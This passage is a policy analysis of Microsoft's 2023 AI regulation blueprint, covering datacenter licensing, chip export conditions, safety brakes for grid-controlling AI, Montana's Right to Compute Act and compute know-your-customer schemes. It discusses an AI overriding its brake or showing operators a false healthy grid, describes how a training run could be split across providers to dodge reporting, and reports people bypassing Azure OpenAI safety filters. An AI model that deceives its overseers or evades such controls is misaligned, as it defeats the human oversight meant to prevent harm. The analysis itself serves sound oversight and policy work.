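A size limit is therefore the wrong way to decide where licensed models may run. The duty to know your cloud already handles this better, because it would require a license for any site, however small, that hosts a highly capable model. A government would need a numerical limit only to find developers who had not applied for a license. For that purpose, it would make more sense to count the total compute a customer uses over several months, preferably across all of an operator's sites, so that developers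 could not stay under the limit by training more slowly or splitting up the work.

### Whether datacenters are a control point

William Dally of Nvidia disputed the idea behind the datacenter license at the September hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told the senators that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development." He said that researchers published their algorithms, developers could send software anywhere in the world instantly, and many of the tools for building AI were open source. American computing platforms might be the most efficient and easiest to use, he said, but companies in Asia and Europe also made AI chips, and other countries would develop AI with or without American parts.

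Dally also warned that if the United States tried to use chips as a chokepoint anyway, customers who couldn't buy American chips would buy them elsewhere, perhaps from Singapore. Programmers would then write software for those chips, and because chips need software to be useful, those chips would become the standard. The United States would lose its lead without stopping anyone from building AI.

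Dally's argument is mostly about other countries. A government doesn't need a monopoly on chips to license the datacenters on its own territory, and it could apply the same rules whether they use Singaporean chips or Nvidia's. The license would lose much of its value if developers moved abroad to avoid the rules, but they would also have to find another site with enough chips and electricity for a frontier training run. Dally granted that American platforms were probably the best available. Alternatives make the control imperfect, but Microsoft's proposal only required it to be useful.

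Dally's point that people can carry a trained model on a USB drive is harder to answer. Once the weights have leaked, a datacenter license can do little to stop someone from running the model for a few people on private hardware. It would do more to limit large-scale use, because offering the model to millions of people, or running thousands of copies at once, would still require a large facility. The license is most valuable before a leak, because its security conditions are meant to prevent the weights from being stolen.

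Better algorithms will probably weaken datacenter licensing more than foreign chips will. As algorithms improve, training a model of a given capability takes less compute, which undermines compute thresholds for models and would also add to the datacenters a regulator has to oversee. The license could still give a regulator reasonable control over whatever requires the most compute at a given time, but less and less control over models at any fixed level of danger.

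Ossoff asked how any of this could work without international law. Smith expected like-minded governments to coordinate, at least in the early years, rather than a global authority. He pointed to banking, where customer checks had done a lot of good for 30 years even though money moves around the world and "nothing is perfect." The comparison is fair up to a point, but dangerous model weights can't be recovered once they escape a datacenter, while a bank that misses one criminal transfer can still catch the next.

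### How much a regulator would need to see

Four days after Microsoft released the blueprint, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published an essay titled *Microsoft's New AI Regulatory Framework & the Coming Battle over Computational Control*. He objected to the control that such a plan would give the government. R Street's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reproduces TIME magazine's summary of his view that preventing unlicensed developers from training frontier systems would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance. He also doubts that other countries, particularly China, would follow the same rules.

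Thierer went further that September, after a debate at the Brookings Institution. In a post collected in Technology Liberation Front's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*, he warned that policymakers might replace a hypothetical danger from powerful AI with a real one, authoritarian control over computing and science. His study *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), written before Microsoft announced its plan, recommends looser cooperation through continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies. Summarizing the study for Technology Liberation Front (2023), he argued that treaties and sanctions can help with some malicious uses of AI, but that a worldwide regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work.

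People with different politics shared the worry about surveillance. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who wanted Congress to ban some uses of AI outright, told the September hearing that he feared a level of surveillance "that we've never before seen" in an attempt to capture the entire chain of AI. He did not think the attempt could succeed. Ossoff said he had raised the question of international control partly because he was concerned about privacy.

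How much surveillance the license requires depends on what the regulator wants to know. Finding large training runs may require fairly little. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on the role of compute providers in AI regulation, finds that these companies already have most of the information they would need. They can use non-confidential data to work out what type of work a customer is doing, such as large-scale training or inference (running a finished model), and how much compute it takes. Cloud companies have to know how many chips their customers use to bill them. Telling a regulator about the few customers who use enormous numbers of chips is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone's computer.

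The paper describes four jobs that compute providers could do for a regulator: secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. Microsoft's proposal assigned datacenter operators some version of all four. Some are much more intrusive than others. An operator can guard a building and count chips without reading anyone's data, but it may need to look at a customer's work to verify that the customer is not designing a virus. Smith's promise to let customers run open-source models in Microsoft's datacenters while blocking harmful uses could require that kind of inspection. He acknowledged in his written testimony that lawmakers would have to balance security and crime prevention against privacy and freedom of expression.

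Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that it may be an unconstitutional search for the US government to force companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google to provide access to users' data. The constitutional risk is greatest when users have protected their data with encryption or confidential computing, which hides data from the datacenter's operator even while the chips are processing it. Lu compares the issue to the old debate over whether technology companies should build "backdoors" into encrypted products for the police.

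Thierer's objection is therefore strong against a license that makes operators responsible for everything their customers do, but much weaker against one that requires them to secure their sites and report very large runs. Microsoft's plan could have become either. The narrower license would not cover small but dangerous models, and a legislator who rejected the broader one because of its surveillance would have to accept that gap.

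### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud

In September, Smith called the cloud layer a key control point and a potential point of vulnerability. A rule that concentrates the most capable models in a limited number of licensed datacenters makes those datacenters more attractive targets, so it matters a great deal whether the license improves security.

In May and June 2023, while Microsoft was promoting the plan, hackers whom the company linked to China broke into its own cloud email service, Exchange Online, and read the mail of US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. By Microsoft's account, the hackers gained access on May 15, ten days before the company released the blueprint. Microsoft learned of the intrusion in mid-June from the State Department, which had noticed unusual activity in its email logs.

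The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts under the Department of Homeland Security, found in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to produce tokens, the digital passes that prove a user has already logged in, so anyone with the key could forge them. Two other failures made the theft much worse. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier but had stopped replacing keys of this kind after the process caused an outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let its tokens open the email of businesses and government agencies too.

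The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. The board also criticized the company for going months without correcting an inaccurate public explanation of how the hackers got the key. Microsoft still did not know how they had gotten it. Smith told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

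The hackers took email, not model weights, so the case doesn't show that Microsoft's AI datacenters were insecure. The weakness was in a login system that served customers in many places, not in the physical security of any building, so an inspector who assessed one datacenter at a time could easily have approved them all. This suggests that a useful license would have to cover the systems that an operator's sites share, including how the operator stores its most sensitive keys, how often it replaces them and what each key gives access to.

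The inspector would also have to look for problems that developed after the license was granted. Microsoft's cloud services for government already had federal security authorization, but this did not prevent the intrusion. The board recommended that the government create a process for reviewing authorized cloud services after especially serious incidents. Microsoft's proposed exchange of threat intelligence might have helped, but a customer discovered this attack, and could do so only because it had paid for more detailed logs. Customers would therefore need to be part of the exchange, and an operator might have to provide those logs to all customers.

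Enforcement would be difficult even if the inspector found the problem. A regulator could credibly threaten to suspend a small operator's license, but suspending Microsoft's would force OpenAI's models off Azure under the know-your-cloud rule and hurt every business that depended on them there. The regulator would probably prefer fines and deadlines for repairs. Suspension would be more realistic if there were several vendors, as Microsoft promised, but only if developers kept their models ready to run on more than one cloud.

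### Exporting chips to licensed datacenters

At the Senate hearing, Smith suggested a way to extend the datacenter license beyond the United States. He said American companies led the world in GPUs, cloud infrastructure and foundation models, and he thought an export control system should tie the three together.

He asked the senators to imagine a country other than China that gave the US government "some qualms" but where it still wanted American technology. The government might let Nvidia export chips there on the condition that they went to a datacenter owned by a trusted company. That company would hold a license for this use, perhaps even a US license. It would run the model securely, check its customers, and have safeguards that put certain uses off limits.

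The idea addresses a weakness in the domestic license, which is that an American regulator has no authority over a datacenter in another country. The regulator can, however, refuse to let the chips leave the United States until the owner agrees to American conditions. This would also give governments a middle option between banning exports to a country they have doubts about and allowing them without restriction. Blumenthal made a similar comparison with nuclear technology, where the United States cooperates with other countries on safety but restricts the sale of sensitive equipment.

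Dally replied that the nuclear comparison fails because AI has no chokepoint, and he repeated his warning that buyers would turn to other suppliers. Smith called this an important point but answered it mainly on moral grounds. He did not want to look back in retirement and say that Microsoft had done something bad because somebody else would have done it. That is a good reason for a company to turn down a sale, but it doesn't show that the restriction would keep the technology from the buyer.

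Dally's objection applies less to Smith's version than to a ban, because foreign buyers could still get the best chips. They would go elsewhere only if they disliked the conditions more than they valued the chips. Enforcement would be harder after delivery, because an owner could move the chips, resell them or let a forbidden customer use them. The government would need to inspect the site for years, with the host country's consent. Smith's version would also favor large American cloud companies, since they were the most likely to count as trusted.

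Three years later, the US government was using export controls without any such license. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by July 9, when The Next Web (2026) covered Smith's reaction. He thought the government had been right to act on the risk from Fable 5, but said it had found it had "only one regulatory tool: an export control."

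The withdrawal shows that a government can quickly get a model off the market when a company runs it on known servers, which supports part of Microsoft's argument about control points. It also shows that this control is crude without licensing. Under the 2023 plan, a regulator might have been able to order tighter security at the datacenters running the model, or limit who could use it there, while leaving it available to everyone else.

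## Safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure

Microsoft proposed requiring any AI system that runs an electricity grid or a water system to have a built-in safety brake that can disengage the AI, with the datacenter operator as a backup. This would be a more selective intervention than pulling a model off the market.

Microsoft took the idea of safety brakes for AI partly from elevators. In the 1850s the public thought Elisha Otis's elevators were too dangerous to ride. At the 1854 World's Fair in New York, Otis cut the cable holding one above a crowd, and the brake caught it at once. City building codes later required such brakes.

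Otis had an easier problem, however, because a snapped cable is obvious and a stopped elevator is safe. An AI system can go wrong without clear signs, and a city can't do without electricity while someone works out what happened.

### The four steps

The government would first define which systems need a brake. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, communications and emergency services. A list of sectors is too broad for this purpose, since a power company may also use AI to draft memos. Microsoft therefore left out low-risk systems such as employee productivity tools and customer service agents, and suggested starting with systems that:

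- make choices that affect a large network, such as a power grid;
- take in data from physical equipment or control it;
- run wholly or partly on their own; and
- could seriously harm people, property, the economy or the environment on a large scale.

Microsoft joined the criteria with "and," which suggests that a system would have to meet all four. An AI that trades securities could do great economic damage, but it would probably not need a brake because it does not direct anything physical.

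In September, Smith kept nearly the same criteria but applied them to "highly capable AI systems." This could leave out a program that can only balance a grid, which is not a highly capable model in Microsoft's sense, though its failure could cause the same blackout. The May wording is better here because it also covers "increasingly autonomous systems" and systems that connect software to physical equipment.

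Next, developers would have to build the brake into the system's design. Brakes could vary in type, but each would have to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate the AI if it behaved in unintended ways. Microsoft also asked for well-designed controls for the people using the system, which matters if a tired operator has to understand an alarm.

The companies running the systems would then have to test and monitor them. Microsoft wanted tests of each component and of the whole system in its planned setting, so a model that had passed its licensing tests would need further testing before it ran a grid. Microsoft also wanted human control to be "provable" at all times, and Smith made the company deploying the system responsible for the proof. Proof is a very high standard for models whose abilities, by Microsoft's own account, nobody can fully predict. A utility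 could more realistically prove that its brake works under specified conditions than that the AI will never do something unexpected.

Finally, the system could run only in a licensed datacenter, whose operator would need a separate way to intervene. Since Microsoft would let a utility build and get a license for its own datacenter, one company might control both layers of protection. The second layer would still help if software failed, but less so if the company's managers had misjudged the danger or were reluctant to shut down an expensive system.

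Smith told the Senate that relatively few AI systems controlled critical infrastructure in 2023. He wanted the rules in place before such systems became common.

### An AI system that balances a grid

Microsoft named the electricity grid as an example but did not explain how the two layers would work there. Suppose an AI system tells power plants every few seconds how much electricity to produce. Supply has to match demand almost exactly. If supply falls short, the frequency of the current, normally 60 cycles per second in the United States, starts to drop. If it drops far enough, automatic equipment cuts off some customers, and power plants may disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse.

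Suppose the AI misreads its data and orders the plants to cut production by 1,000 megawatts, although demand has not changed. The application-level brake could be a simple program that sits between the AI and the plants. It would check each order against limits that engineers set, such as a maximum change of 200 megawatts a minute without human approval. It would block this order, disconnect the AI, alert the control room and leave the plants at their last safe settings.

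A faulty order is harder to detect when it is unusual but not obviously wrong. A large change, for example, might be the correct response to a failed power line. Tighter limits would catch more errors, but they would also disengage the AI more often when it was working properly. Engineers would have to set the limits for every installation, and a regulator would have to judge whether those limits were sensible.

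If the brake failed, the datacenter operator could cut the connection between the AI and the grid, or stop the servers running the AI. But the operator might see only that the servers were busy and sending data, not that the grid was about to run short of power. The operator would probably need a direct alarm from the utility and an agreement allowing it to act immediately. This remote switch would also create a new risk, since an attacker who gained control of it could shut off the AI when the grid most depended on it.

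The grid would still need constant control after the AI was disengaged, because demand keeps changing and the plants' last safe settings would soon be wrong. People can't recalculate the output of every plant every few seconds, so a conventional control program would have to take over almost at once. Human operators would supervise it and make larger decisions, such as whether to start another plant. The utility would have to run this program outside the AI's datacenter, because the datacenter operator might otherwise shut it down along with the AI. The staff would also need regular practice in running the grid without the AI.

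Switching off an AI system is not always safe. Microsoft's examples include airplane collision avoidance systems, which help pilots keep flying safely because a plane can't stop in midair. Microsoft's blueprint mentions resilience and allows a brake to slow a system instead of halting it, but none of its four steps requires a working substitute for the AI.

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) addressed this problem more completely than Microsoft's proposal had. It would have required companies using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return control to people within a reasonable time. Before a full shutdown, companies would have had to consider what disruption it might cause. They would also have needed a tested plan for continuing to operate without the AI.

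### Federal advice and state law

In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security released a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It divides responsibilities among five groups, including cloud providers, AI developers, and the owners and operators of infrastructure. This resembles Microsoft's idea of a different rule for each layer of the technology, but the department left it to companies to adopt the practices, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

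The DHS framework mostly asks cloud providers to take ordinary security measures. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reports that they should vet their suppliers, control access, physically protect their datacenters and monitor for anomalous activity. The law firm blog Alston Privacy adds that they should scan for vulnerabilities, set up clear ways to report suspicious activity, and work with customers on backup plans for critical services. Neither summary mentions a requirement that cloud providers be able to disengage a customer's AI.

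The backup plans address part of what Microsoft's four steps leave out. But a provider that focuses on keeping a service available will design it to restart after an interruption or move to other servers. If the AI itself is the problem, those features could bring it back just after someone has stopped it. A datacenter with both backups and a brake would have to prevent the backups from restarting an AI that the brake had stopped.

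Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who introduced the Montana bill, requested an amendment that removed its shutdown requirement, according to a version printed by the Montana Legislature. The legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized framework, such as the one from NIST that Microsoft had recommended. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts.

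| Issue | Microsoft's 2023 plan | Montana bill as introduced | Montana law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaging the AI | Developer builds in a brake | Company must be able to return control to people | No duty |
| Operating without the AI | Not among the four steps | Fallback mechanism and redundancy plan | No duty |
| Testing | Regular tests of the system and its safety measures | Annual review and testing of the risk policy, including the fallback | No duty |
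| Risk management policy | NIST framework, recommended separately | Required | Required, but only after deployment |
| Intervention by the datacenter operator | Condition of the datacenter license | No duty | No duty |

The law sets no deadline for writing the policy and no penalty for failing to write one. A utility could put an AI system in charge of its grid before considering the risks, instead of designing the system with a brake.

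The amendment also narrowed the law to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision," a term the act does not define. The act also excludes AI intended for "a narrow procedural task," and a utility might argue that adjusting the output of power plants is such a task. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* notes that the law relies on a list of 22 categories of critical infrastructure, but a facility's presence on the list does not determine whether its AI is covered.

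The main purpose of Montana's act is to limit regulation, and those limits would make Microsoft's plan harder for a state to adopt. State and local governments may restrict the lawful private use of computing resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. MultiState compares this test to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The act counts permits and conditions as restrictions, so a state license for AI datacenters would probably have to pass the test.

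Montana's original bill listed the ability to shut down infrastructure AI as an example of a compelling interest. The amendment replaced this example with the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still defend a brake requirement in court, but without the statute's explicit support. A federal license would not face this obstacle because the act does not affect federal law.

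The act's limits on regulation have already caused disputes. *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reported local officials' complaints that the act restricted their power over unpopular development. In November 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) reported that CubCloud AI was using the act to challenge Missoula's ban on datacenters. These disputes are about local development, not safety brakes, but they suggest a company would also be willing to use the act against a datacenter license.

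Other states have considered similar laws. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which a House committee advanced, also combines limits on regulation with risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

### Whether an AI could work around its brake

In the blueprint, Microsoft raised the objection that if AI became more capable than people, it might override the brake, or predict how people would respond and work around them.

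Engineers can reduce the first danger by keeping the brake out of the AI's reach, for example on separate hardware that the AI has no password for. The datacenter operator's switch would also help, unless another AI system with similar weaknesses managed the datacenter. The second danger is harder to address because the brake could work perfectly and nobody would use it. If the grid's human operators relied on the same AI for forecasts and alarms, it could show them a healthy grid while the real one was failing. They would need independent instruments to notice the failure.

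Microsoft replied by citing the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which both models passed because they lacked the dangerous capabilities being tested for. The results were reassuring about the models of early 2023, but the objection concerned more capable models that did not yet exist. Microsoft partly conceded the point by calling for continued research and an industry-wide commitment to testing. It also used the objection to argue for regulating highly capable models, which makes sense because a regulator can rely on a brake only if it has evidence that the model can't defeat it.

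Those tests are now old and provide no assurance about the models of 2026. By then Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, was describing control as a much harder problem. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) called controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity "already an immense challenge." He was mainly criticizing Anthropic for training its models to think they might be conscious, which he argued could make control impossible. The essay shows how seriously he took the problem, but it offers no test results to show whether a particular model could get past a brake.

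In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised several layers of safety to keep its high-risk models and applications within human control. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft that the company released on September 14, would add another layer by training the models themselves not to resist human control. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models would have to accept shutdown, and fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

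This approach complements a brake but can't replace one. Training could make a model less likely to hide a problem from the people who would use the brake, but a model that accepts shutdown in thousands of tests might still behave differently in an emergency unlike any of them. A brake outside the model is supposed to work even if training has failed. Even when the shutdown works, the utility needs another way to balance the grid.

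Microsoft had not yet used its draft code of conduct in training. According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), the company opened the draft to public consultation and planned to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027. The code is for Microsoft's in-house AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). It would give no assurance to a utility that ran its grid with another developer's model, even if the model ran in a Microsoft datacenter. The 2023 proposal would have required a safety brake regardless of which company made the model.

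## Knowing the customer and labeling the content

The duty to "know your customer" is meant for cases where someone uses an AI system that works as designed to do harm, such as a fraudster who wants convincing fake emails from a bank, whereas a safety brake is meant for a system that goes wrong. Microsoft wanted a company somewhere between the chips and the user to identify such people, but it was less clear about which company should do so.

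### Who would have to know whom

In the foreword to the May blueprint, Smith gave the duty to know the customer to whichever company deals directly with that customer, at least for sensitive uses. That could be the model's developer, the company behind an application, or the cloud operator. Later in the document, Microsoft gave the duty to the cloud operator and added that people still had to work out who should collect and keep which customer data.

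In September, Smith started with the cloud operator, which he said might have to know the customers using a highly capable model on its machines in high-risk or other sensitive cases. Developers and the operators of highly sensitive applications might sometimes have the same duty. This position differs from the blueprint's foreword, but not much from its body.

The choice matters because there are often several companies between the datacenter and the user. Suppose a startup sells a chemistry assistant built on GPT-4, which it accesses through Azure. Under the foreword's rule, the startup would have to know its subscribers, and Microsoft would have to know the startup. Under the September wording, Microsoft would have to know the customers "accessing the model," which could mean the startup or all its subscribers. If it means the subscribers, the startup would have to give its customer list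 to a much larger company that may sell a competing product.

The foreword's rule is more workable, since only the startup deals with the subscriber. But Microsoft would depend on the startup's checks, which might be careless. Banks have the same problem when they handle payments for another bank's customers.

As part of the customer duty, Microsoft's May blueprint suggested that datacenter operators report any use of compute that looked like a large training run. Smith's written testimony in September leaves this out, so only the developer would notify the regulator. Without the operator's report, the regulator loses its main cross-check when a developer fails to give notice. Smith did not explain the omission, and he may just have been shortening the proposal.

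At the hearing, the senators who raised customer checks were thinking mainly of foreign governments. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked how Microsoft and the rest of the industry could counter Chinese influence campaigns. Smith suggested new export controls and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, so that a company would know who was abusing its service and could stop them more easily. Blackburn compared this to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, and asked whether companies should also be careful about countries that might misuse their technology. Smith said, "Generally, yes," but wanted to look at specific scenarios and identify the higher-risk ones.

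KYC is a fairly weak defense against influence campaigns, because someone can write thousands of misleading posts with ordinary accounts and very little compute. Smith estimated that the Russian government was spending more than $1 billion a year on such operations, which would be enough to set up many front companies that look legitimate.

Blumenthal raised a case that suits KYC better. He said that most AI companies rent their computing, and that cloud providers must not become a way around export controls. He added that a company leasing out a supercomputer had to make sure its customer "isn't the People's Liberation Army." He didn't pose this as a question, and Smith's next answer was about jobs.

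A month later, Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out the same gap Blumenthal had described. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, they noted that US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental over the internet. American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving them access. Egan and Heim still opposed a complete ban on rentals to China because it would push customers toward other suppliers. They also argued that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, which is not possible once a chip has been exported.

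### From the bank to the datacenter

Egan and Heim cite Microsoft's call for KYC and add much of the detail it lacked. Each step of their scheme has a counterpart in banking. The scheme would apply only to customers whose total compute passed a threshold, which they suggest initially setting near the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2.

| Step | What a bank does | What a compute provider would do |
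|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verifies the customer and the people who ultimately own the company | Does the same, using proof of incorporation, lists of directors, and details of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it |
| Risk profile | Assesses each customer and investigates the riskier ones more closely | Asks what the compute is for, and checks sanctions lists, foreign ties and unexplained funding |
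| Monitoring | Watches transactions for suspicious activity | Watches how much compute the customer uses, and whether the pattern fits the stated purpose |
| Report | Reports suspicious activity to the Treasury | Reports customers who match a high-risk profile defined by the government |

Identity checks are the easiest of the banking rules to apply to cloud providers. A customer that can afford to train a frontier model is a substantial company, and it has already given its bank most of the information these checks require. The main danger is a shell company that hides the real owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it, so a cloud provider would have to do more of the work of identifying owners itself.

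Risk profiles are harder to develop because banks and governments have decades of experience with what money laundering looks like, but nobody has a comparable record of dangerous training runs. Some of Egan and Heim's possible warning signs are also crude. One is a senior manager's current affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern," which would cover many honest scientists. A cautious provider might refuse such customers rather than investigate them, as banks have sometimes done with whole groups they considered risky.

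Monitoring differs even more. A bank can see the sender, amount and recipient of a transfer, but a bill for computing shows only the customer and the amount, not what the customer made with the computing.

The history of bank reporting suggests that the duty would also need penalties. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. It also led customers to evade the rules more often by splitting large cash transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring.

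Banking KYC is also expensive. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The AI version should cost far less as long as the threshold stays high, since it would apply to a small number of customers at a few large providers. But Microsoft also wanted customer checks for sensitive uses, which could involve customers of any size.

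### What a cloud provider can see

What a provider knows about a customer depends on whether it rents out chips or runs a model for the customer. A customer that rents chips brings its own software and data. *Governing Through the Cloud* sorts the information available to the provider into five kinds, based on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider usually have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
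|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often, with false details |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Activity across a group of machines | Electricity use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Sometimes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
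| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

The provider therefore has better evidence about the size of a job than about its purpose, though it can often tell what type of job it is. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchanging data in regular patterns but sending little to the internet. Serving a finished model to the public involves more internet traffic, which usually rises and falls with demand.

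Software can learn to recognize these patterns. In one experiment that *Governing Through the Cloud* describes, researchers used records from more than 3,000 jobs to identify, with 95 percent accuracy, which of ten model designs was running. The test was easier than real life, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves and nobody was trying to hide anything. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. The paper recommends asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with the pattern, and investigating when the two don't match.

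None of this would show the provider whether a customer training a biology model wanted to design vaccines or viruses. The provider could ask, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that the answer is hard to verify. Confidential computing, which hides the customer's work even from the provider, makes inspection even harder. The same technology might eventually let a customer prove one fact, such as that it had run a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. In early 2024 this was still mostly a research project.

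A provider that runs the model itself can see misuse that it could not see if it only rented out chips. When a business sends requests to GPT-4 through the Azure OpenAI Service, they pass through Microsoft's systems, where filters can block a dangerous question or answer. A single legal duty to "know your customer" would therefore require quite different things from the same company, depending on which service it was selling.

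### A training run on 10,000 chips

Suppose a company rents 10,000 chips for 90 days to train a model. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100. Training uses 40 percent of that on average, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

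The operator can estimate this from its bills, which would show 21.6 million chip-hours. It might not know the 40 percent figure, but it could calculate that the chips would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed. The operator would therefore know that the run could not have reached the US threshold of 10²⁶, and that it would have passed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ if the chips had averaged more than 13 percent of their top speed.

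Whether the operator would report the run depends on the rule:

- Under Microsoft's May proposal, it probably would. Microsoft gave no number, but 10,000 linked chips running for three months is certainly "consistent with" a large training run.
- Under Smith's September testimony, it would not. Only the developer might have to give notice.
- Under a rule that used the EU's threshold, it would, and the run would cross the line on day 29.
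- Under a rule that used the US threshold, it would not. The company would have to continue at the same rate for about 289 days to reach 10²⁶.

Egan and Heim suggest warning the operator when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁵, the warnings would come on about days 15 and 23. The operator would probably know much earlier, since few customers can get 10,000 chips without first negotiating with its sales staff. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this order would cost about $43 million.

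A customer's total compute is also a poor guide to the size of any one model. Egan and Heim note that experiments can bring a developer's total to between two and four times what the final training run needs, so a company could pass the threshold while training only models well below it. A rule based on customer totals would therefore identify the big developers but not which of their models deserved attention.

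A company that wanted to avoid a report could divide the job among several providers. With a threshold of 10²⁵, it would need four.

| How the company divides the job | Chips at each provider | Days at each provider | Operations each provider would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 10,000 | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Two providers at the same time | 5,000 | 90 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Four providers at the same time | 2,500 | 90 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
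| Four providers, one after another | 10,000 | 22.5 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |

Using four providers in sequence is the easier way to do this. The company saves the partly trained model, copies it to the next provider and continues training. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers measure the rate of use as well as the total, so that they can catch this. At the speed and utilization assumed here, any customer with more than about 3,200 chips could pass 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A rule based on that rate would flag the company at all four providers, because it would use 10,000 chips at each.

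The same rule would miss four providers working at the same time with 2,500 chips each. But the chips would have to keep exchanging updates over slow connections between companies, which made this a bad way to train a large model in 2023. Engineers have since found ways to exchange updates less often. In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), on machines from 30 independent providers across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly one five-hundredth of the run in the example. INTELLECT-1 was far from a frontier model, but its training makes it harder to assume that a serious run must happen in one place.

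Somebody has to add up the parts to catch a run divided in this way. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about their customers, but they warn that antitrust law may restrict this among competitors. One solution is a form of encryption that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. A simpler one is for every provider to report usage above a fairly low threshold to the same regulator, which would add it up. Either method fails if the company rents from each provider under a different name, so an accurate compute count depends on reliable identity checks.

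### Three cases from Microsoft's own services

Since 2023 Microsoft has acted on its own initiative against several customers and intruders. No law required it to do what the blueprint proposed. Three of these cases show which parts of the proposed duty would have helped.

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI had closed accounts used by five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models for small jobs, such as translating documents, fixing code, looking up public information and drafting text for phishing emails. The companies had found no significant attack that relied on the models.

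Compute reporting would not have helped catch these groups, since they needed very little compute. The companies caught them because Microsoft was already tracking their other activities and could help OpenAI connect the groups to its accounts. This supports Microsoft's idea of sharing threat intelligence. Because the accounts were OpenAI's, it also supports Smith's suggestion in September that developers might sometimes need to know their customers. The announcement can't show how many other groups remained undetected.

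The second case involved people who were not customers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had stolen access keys from paying Azure OpenAI customers. According to Microsoft, the group built software to get around the service's safety filters and sold access to others, who used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

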